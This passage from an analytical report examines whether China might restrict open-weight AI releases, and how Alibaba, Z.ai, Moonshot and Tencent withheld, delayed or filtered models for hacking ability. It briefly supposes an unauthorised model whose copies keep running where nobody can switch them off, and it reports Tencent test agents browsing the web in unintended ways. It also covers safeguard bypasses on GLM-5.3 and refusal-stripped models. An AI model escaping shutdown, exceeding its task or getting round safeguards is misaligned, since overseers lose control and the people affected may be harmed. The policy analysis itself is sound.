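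Attribution is also difficult. CrowdStrike had only "moderate" confidence that a Chinese speaker was behind the South Korean attacks, based on messages in Chinese and the use of large language models and ARTEX. ARTEX is poor evidence of nationality because anyone can download it, and Chinese AI tools in general become weaker evidence as more people use them. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has seen Chinese groups, North Korean state hackers and ordinary criminals using ARTEX.

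Misattributed cyberattacks could give Beijing a reason to worry about openness even if its own networks are unaffected. If a North Korean group used DeepSeek to rob a bank, investigators might blame China. But this confusion would also make it easier for Beijing to deny accusations that are true, so officials may be content with it.

The victim's nationality affects who puts pressure on Chinese officials. South Korean banks can complain to Seoul, and Seoul can complain to Beijing, but Beijing can deny knowing anything about the attack. If the same attack emptied accounts at a Chinese bank, the bank and its regulators would demand an explanation from their own government. The security ministry would have to find the cause, and nobody could dismiss the damage as foreign disinformation.

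An attack on Chinese infrastructure might not lead Beijing to restrict open-weight releases. If investigators blamed the National Security Agency, officials would see little point in withholding Chinese models from it. They would have a much better reason to restrict releases if a criminal gang had used a recent Chinese model and couldn't have done the same damage with an older one. To prove that, investigators would probably need the attackers' records, because developers don't receive logs from models running on private hardware. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in the Vapor Panda case, so investigators could find such proof with luck.

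### Incidents that would be harder to ignore

The cyber incident most likely to lead to a restriction is a criminal attack on Chinese hospitals, banks or power companies that investigators trace to a Chinese open-weight model. It would hurt people Beijing is responsible for, and withholding the next model might help prevent further attacks. Officials would probably target models with strong offensive cyber abilities, since they would have no reason to stop the release of a small translation model.

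The location of a biological plot would matter less to Beijing. If police in Europe arrested someone who had used Qwen to plan the release of a pathogen, Chinese officials couldn't treat it as a foreign problem, because the disease might have spread to China. Webster thinks even a proof of concept, such as one in a laboratory, "could capture leaders' imaginations and motivate new controls". A biological plot would also resemble Covid much more than a cyberattack would, and after years of rejecting blame for that pandemic, Beijing would badly want to avoid blame for another.

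The evidence in such a case could still be ambiguous. A suspect's computer might show that he had asked Qwen about viruses, but prosecutors might struggle to prove that he learned anything he couldn't have found in a textbook. A controlled experiment would be more convincing. If a Chinese laboratory found that amateurs with an open model got much further than amateurs with a search engine, officials would have evidence from their own scientists rather than a foreign accusation they could dispute.

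A model that acted without authorisation would probably have the least direct effect on open releases. Beijing can learn from such an incident at an American company without changing anything, and Chinese companies have so far kept publishing their models. An accident at a Chinese company would be more serious, but regulators could identify the company, stop the system and order better controls. They would have reason to blame open weights only if copies kept running on machines that nobody could find or switch off, or if people kept restarting them from public downloads.

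In any of these cases, officials could restrict only the successors of the model involved. Webster cites Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks a major incident could well lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases while still allowing others.

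## What Chinese developers have already held back

No public order has stopped a Chinese open-weight release, but in 2026 four leading developers published less than they could have, or published it later. Alibaba kept its best models closed. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for a security review, and Moonshot and Tencent left material on hacking out of their models' training. A company might do any of this to earn more money, prevent harm or satisfy officials, and the most likely reason differs by company.

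### Alibaba's closed flagships

Alibaba began closing its top models well before the commerce ministry's talks. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* shows that the company released a proprietary flagship in September 2025, though Transpacifica dates Alibaba's first to spring 2026. Customers could use Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, only through Alibaba's chatbot and API. Jordamøn's *The open-source runway* (2026) reports that Alibaba also kept every later frontier model behind its API, and launched three more closed models within three days around the start of April 2026. Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes".

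Revenue explains these decisions best. Qwen3-Max came out about nine months before the ministry's talks, so the talks can't have caused the change. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also kept publishing their best models that spring, and Transpacifica infers from this that Alibaba was following its own strategy. According to Jordamøn, Alibaba wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. The company also closed its video generators, which fear of cyberattacks doesn't explain, because a video generator can't carry one out. It had published the weights of WAN 2.1 and 2.2, but it offered WAN 2.5 and later versions only as a paid service. More than 100 developers backed a request for the WAN 2.5 weights, but Alibaba hadn't released them by April.

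It is harder to tell why Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max. Alibaba launched the model on 16 November, a month after the ministries proposed their export rules, and upgraded its security measures at the same time, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) puts its size at 2.4 trillion parameters, so under the draft rules Alibaba would need a licence to publish the weights but not to sell access through an API. However, Moonshot had published a larger model 11 days earlier. The draft may have made an open release less attractive to Alibaba, but the company had been closing its best models for more than a year and already had reasons to do so. Alibaba says in its press release that it will release smaller open-weight Qwen4 models "soon", but doesn't give sizes or a date.

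### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said it needed time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the controls are systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users.

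Working with Chinese security teams, the company had also found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. It had publicly disclosed 53 of them by the launch, according to MyBigPlunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects.

Z.ai then published the weights in August, as promised. The warnings can still protect people after the release, because a project that has fixed a flaw stays safer whoever downloads the model. Most of the other controls stop working once the model is downloaded, and its training to refuse seems weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in at least 64% of simulated tests. Anthropic, a competitor with an interest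 in the result, published the work, but the result fits what government testers found with other Chinese models.

Two weeks is also a short time to fix more than 2,000 flaws, and anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could use it to look for the same flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

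Z.ai had attended the ministry's talks, so it may have known that officials were uneasy. But it had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and it advertised a score close to that of Mythos 5. A company trying to reassure officials would probably have drawn less attention to this ability. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, a principled argument that also helped promote the model.

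Z.ai's delay alone is weak evidence of its motive. In July Moonshot also waited 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes the wait to settling technical details with partners. The warnings are better evidence that Z.ai was worried about harm, since they took a lot of work that an ordinary product launch doesn't require.

### Moonshot's experiment with training data

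Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said that it had deliberately limited the model's ability to hack because it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the company released the weights on 5 November.

Moonshot found that material on hacking and vulnerability research had entered both mid-training, in which a developer feeds a partly trained model more specialised text, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The company removed the material from both stages and kept general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

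To measure the effect, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions. Both had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the unrestricted version solved 90.5% of the problems and K3.1 Pro solved 81.0%. The precautions doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still solved about nine-tenths as many problems as the unrestricted version.

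Comparing two similar versions is a good design because it separates the effect of the missing data from other changes since the previous model. But Moonshot wrote and ran the test itself, and nobody has independently verified the result it reported.

Other scores make the restriction look modest. The table combines Moonshot's comparison, published in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, with the British and American government result for K3.

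| Model | Moonshot's internal test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the precautions | 90.5% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 85.7% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32% |

On ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro scored over 40 points higher than K3, more than double K3's score, and about as high as the strongest American models did when the two governments tested K3 in July. Different organisations ran these tests, so small differences mean little, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to differences in testing. Moonshot's precautions slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but did not stop it.

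The word "absolute" also makes Moonshot's aim easy to meet. If the absolute frontier includes closed American models, Moonshot can publish any of its models until it overtakes the American ones.

### How long the protection lasts

Removing the training data that teaches a dangerous skill should protect people for longer than training the model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the skill, so a user who removes the refusals can use it immediately. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that people have already published thousands of versions of open models on Hugging Face with the refusals removed. If a model never learned the skill properly, someone has to teach it, which takes suitable data, expertise and enough computing power to train a very large model.

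That would stop most amateurs, but not an intelligence service or a rich criminal group. The protection could therefore last only until one capable group retrains the model and shares the result, because anyone could then download it. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much effort the retraining would take. Petropoulos and colleagues discuss related methods that erase risky knowledge from a finished model. Critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail when someone tries to get around them, but the three researchers think it is too early to give up on them.

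K3.1 Pro may also have more security knowledge than the announcement suggests, because Moonshot built it on K3 and it probably kept what K3 had learned. K3's weights remain public, and NIST reports that the model attempted offensive operations when government testers asked it to. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect".

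### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November after making a similar change. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company trained the model to identify software flaws and help fix them, but excluded training material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's security staff found no sign that Hy4 gave attackers more help, and the company found in tests that the model couldn't make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Tencent said it was committed to "a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release". It planned to publish the weights later with a report on its safety tests, but it isn't clear whether it has.

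Tencent had sounded less cautious in August, when it published the weights of a preview version. Its *Hy4 Preview* said that "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks". If Tencent trained the preview without the same exclusions, attackers can use the preview instead.

A recent incident also gave Tencent its own reason to take safety more seriously, whatever officials wanted. In October it disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. Researchers said agents linked to its cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting.

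### DeepSeek as the exception

Ding and Anderson list companies that reduced a model's offensive abilities or reviewed a model before release. DeepSeek isn't on the list, even though they single out its models as popular with hackers. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test, so DeepSeek probably hadn't reduced its offensive abilities much.

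State media nevertheless cited DeepSeek as an example of successful compliance with the new export registration. MiniMax, the other example, said it had registered some recent and forthcoming models for open release, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. It would be strange for Beijing to leave DeepSeek out if it had privately ordered every leading developer to weaken its models. Officials may have approached DeepSeek later, after CrowdStrike reported the attacks in 14 countries. If so, its next model should show the effect.

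### Telling the motives apart

Government pressure is a plausible reason for the changes at Moonshot and Tencent, because both companies announced them within three weeks of the draft export rules. Moonshot can't have been responding to the published text, because it had only eight days to filter its data, train two versions and compare them. But it may have known about the rules beforehand. Officials had been working on the revision since the first half of the year and took advice from companies, according to a state media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

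Tencent's exclusions also follow the draft closely. The draft would license technology for finding flaws and ban technology for writing attacks, and Tencent kept flaw-finding in Hy4's training but removed attack-writing. However, a company worried about harm could easily draw the same line, since defenders mostly need to find flaws. Tencent's tests for biological risks are better evidence of independent concern, because none of the draft's AI entries covers biological weapons.

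Revenue is a poor direct explanation for removing hacking data, since customers don't pay more for a model that knows less. But it may matter indirectly. Moonshot depends on publishing its flagship models, and losing the right to do so would hurt it far more than scoring a few points lower on a hacking test. So its managers could have removed the data to protect that right, even if they weren't worried about harm.

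In July, Transpacifica suggested watching for closed-only releases from labs that used to publish their best models, and for signs of government-required limits in open models. Alibaba isn't an example of the first because it had already closed its flagship models. The limits at Moonshot and Tencent may be examples of the second, but neither company has said that anyone required them.

The final export catalogue could help explain why Moonshot filtered out hacking data. If the ministries dropped the ban on malicious-code technology and Moonshot then put the data back, the law was probably its reason. If Moonshot kept filtering and other labs joined it, concern about harm would be more likely. Similar cuts at every major lab in the same month, including DeepSeek, would point to an instruction. Alibaba's motive is easier to test. Publishing an old flagship once customers had stopped paying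 for it would suggest that Alibaba had held it back for commercial reasons. A company worried about what the model could do would have less reason to release it, unless defences had improved in the meantime.

### Smaller models, reviews and licences

Publishing smaller models instead of the flagship protects people only if the smaller models are less dangerous. Size is an unreliable guide to danger, so each small version would need its own test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the light version in its family, beat the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3.1 Pro at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai also published a smaller model, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash, under a licence that allows almost any use.

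A review before release is useful if the testers examine what an attacker could turn the model into. In 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to do this. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the result was no more dangerous than models people could already use. Petropoulos and colleagues describe the approach as sensible but point out that OpenAI was judging its own work against a changing set of available models. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests. Tencent's promised report would be more convincing if it covered a modified Hy4 as well as the version Tencent trained.

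Licence terms have so far protected developers' income more than safety. A company that sells access to K3.1 Pro and earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The 2025 K2 licence required only attribution from very large products (Willison, 2026). Moonshot could use the new agreements to make large hosting companies watch for misuse, but criminals who run their own copies would ignore the terms.

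### Whether restraint makes a ban more likely

Voluntary restraint gives Beijing an alternative to stopping releases. A developer that weakens its model enough could stay below the draft's threshold for malicious-code technology and still publish. Officials would get a safer model without explaining why China had turned against open source. In November, a planning official told reporters that China intended to build security measures into the development process, according to Ding and Anderson. Moonshot and Tencent have in effect started doing that.

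The same companies have also shown that models can remain competitive despite such limits. After Moonshot removed the hacking data, K3.1 Pro still ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, which measures how well models handle real users' tasks, and came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test. An official who wanted to require filtering could cite those results. However, filtering would also leave defenders with a less capable model for testing their own systems.

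K3.1 Pro's success shows that a developer can filter its data and still produce a successful model, but not that China could manage without releasing weights. Alibaba has managed without open flagships, but Moonshot has fewer other resources to rely on.

Voluntary filtering also works badly if one strong developer opts out, since attackers need only one good model. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous. Officials who care about this risk have a reason to make the precautions compulsory, and Moonshot's results make it harder for companies to object.

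The changes in 2026 therefore make Beijing more likely to impose conditions on open releases and less likely to ban them altogether, at least while the conditions seem to work. If someone used a filtered model in a serious attack in China, officials would have much less reason to believe that filtering was enough.
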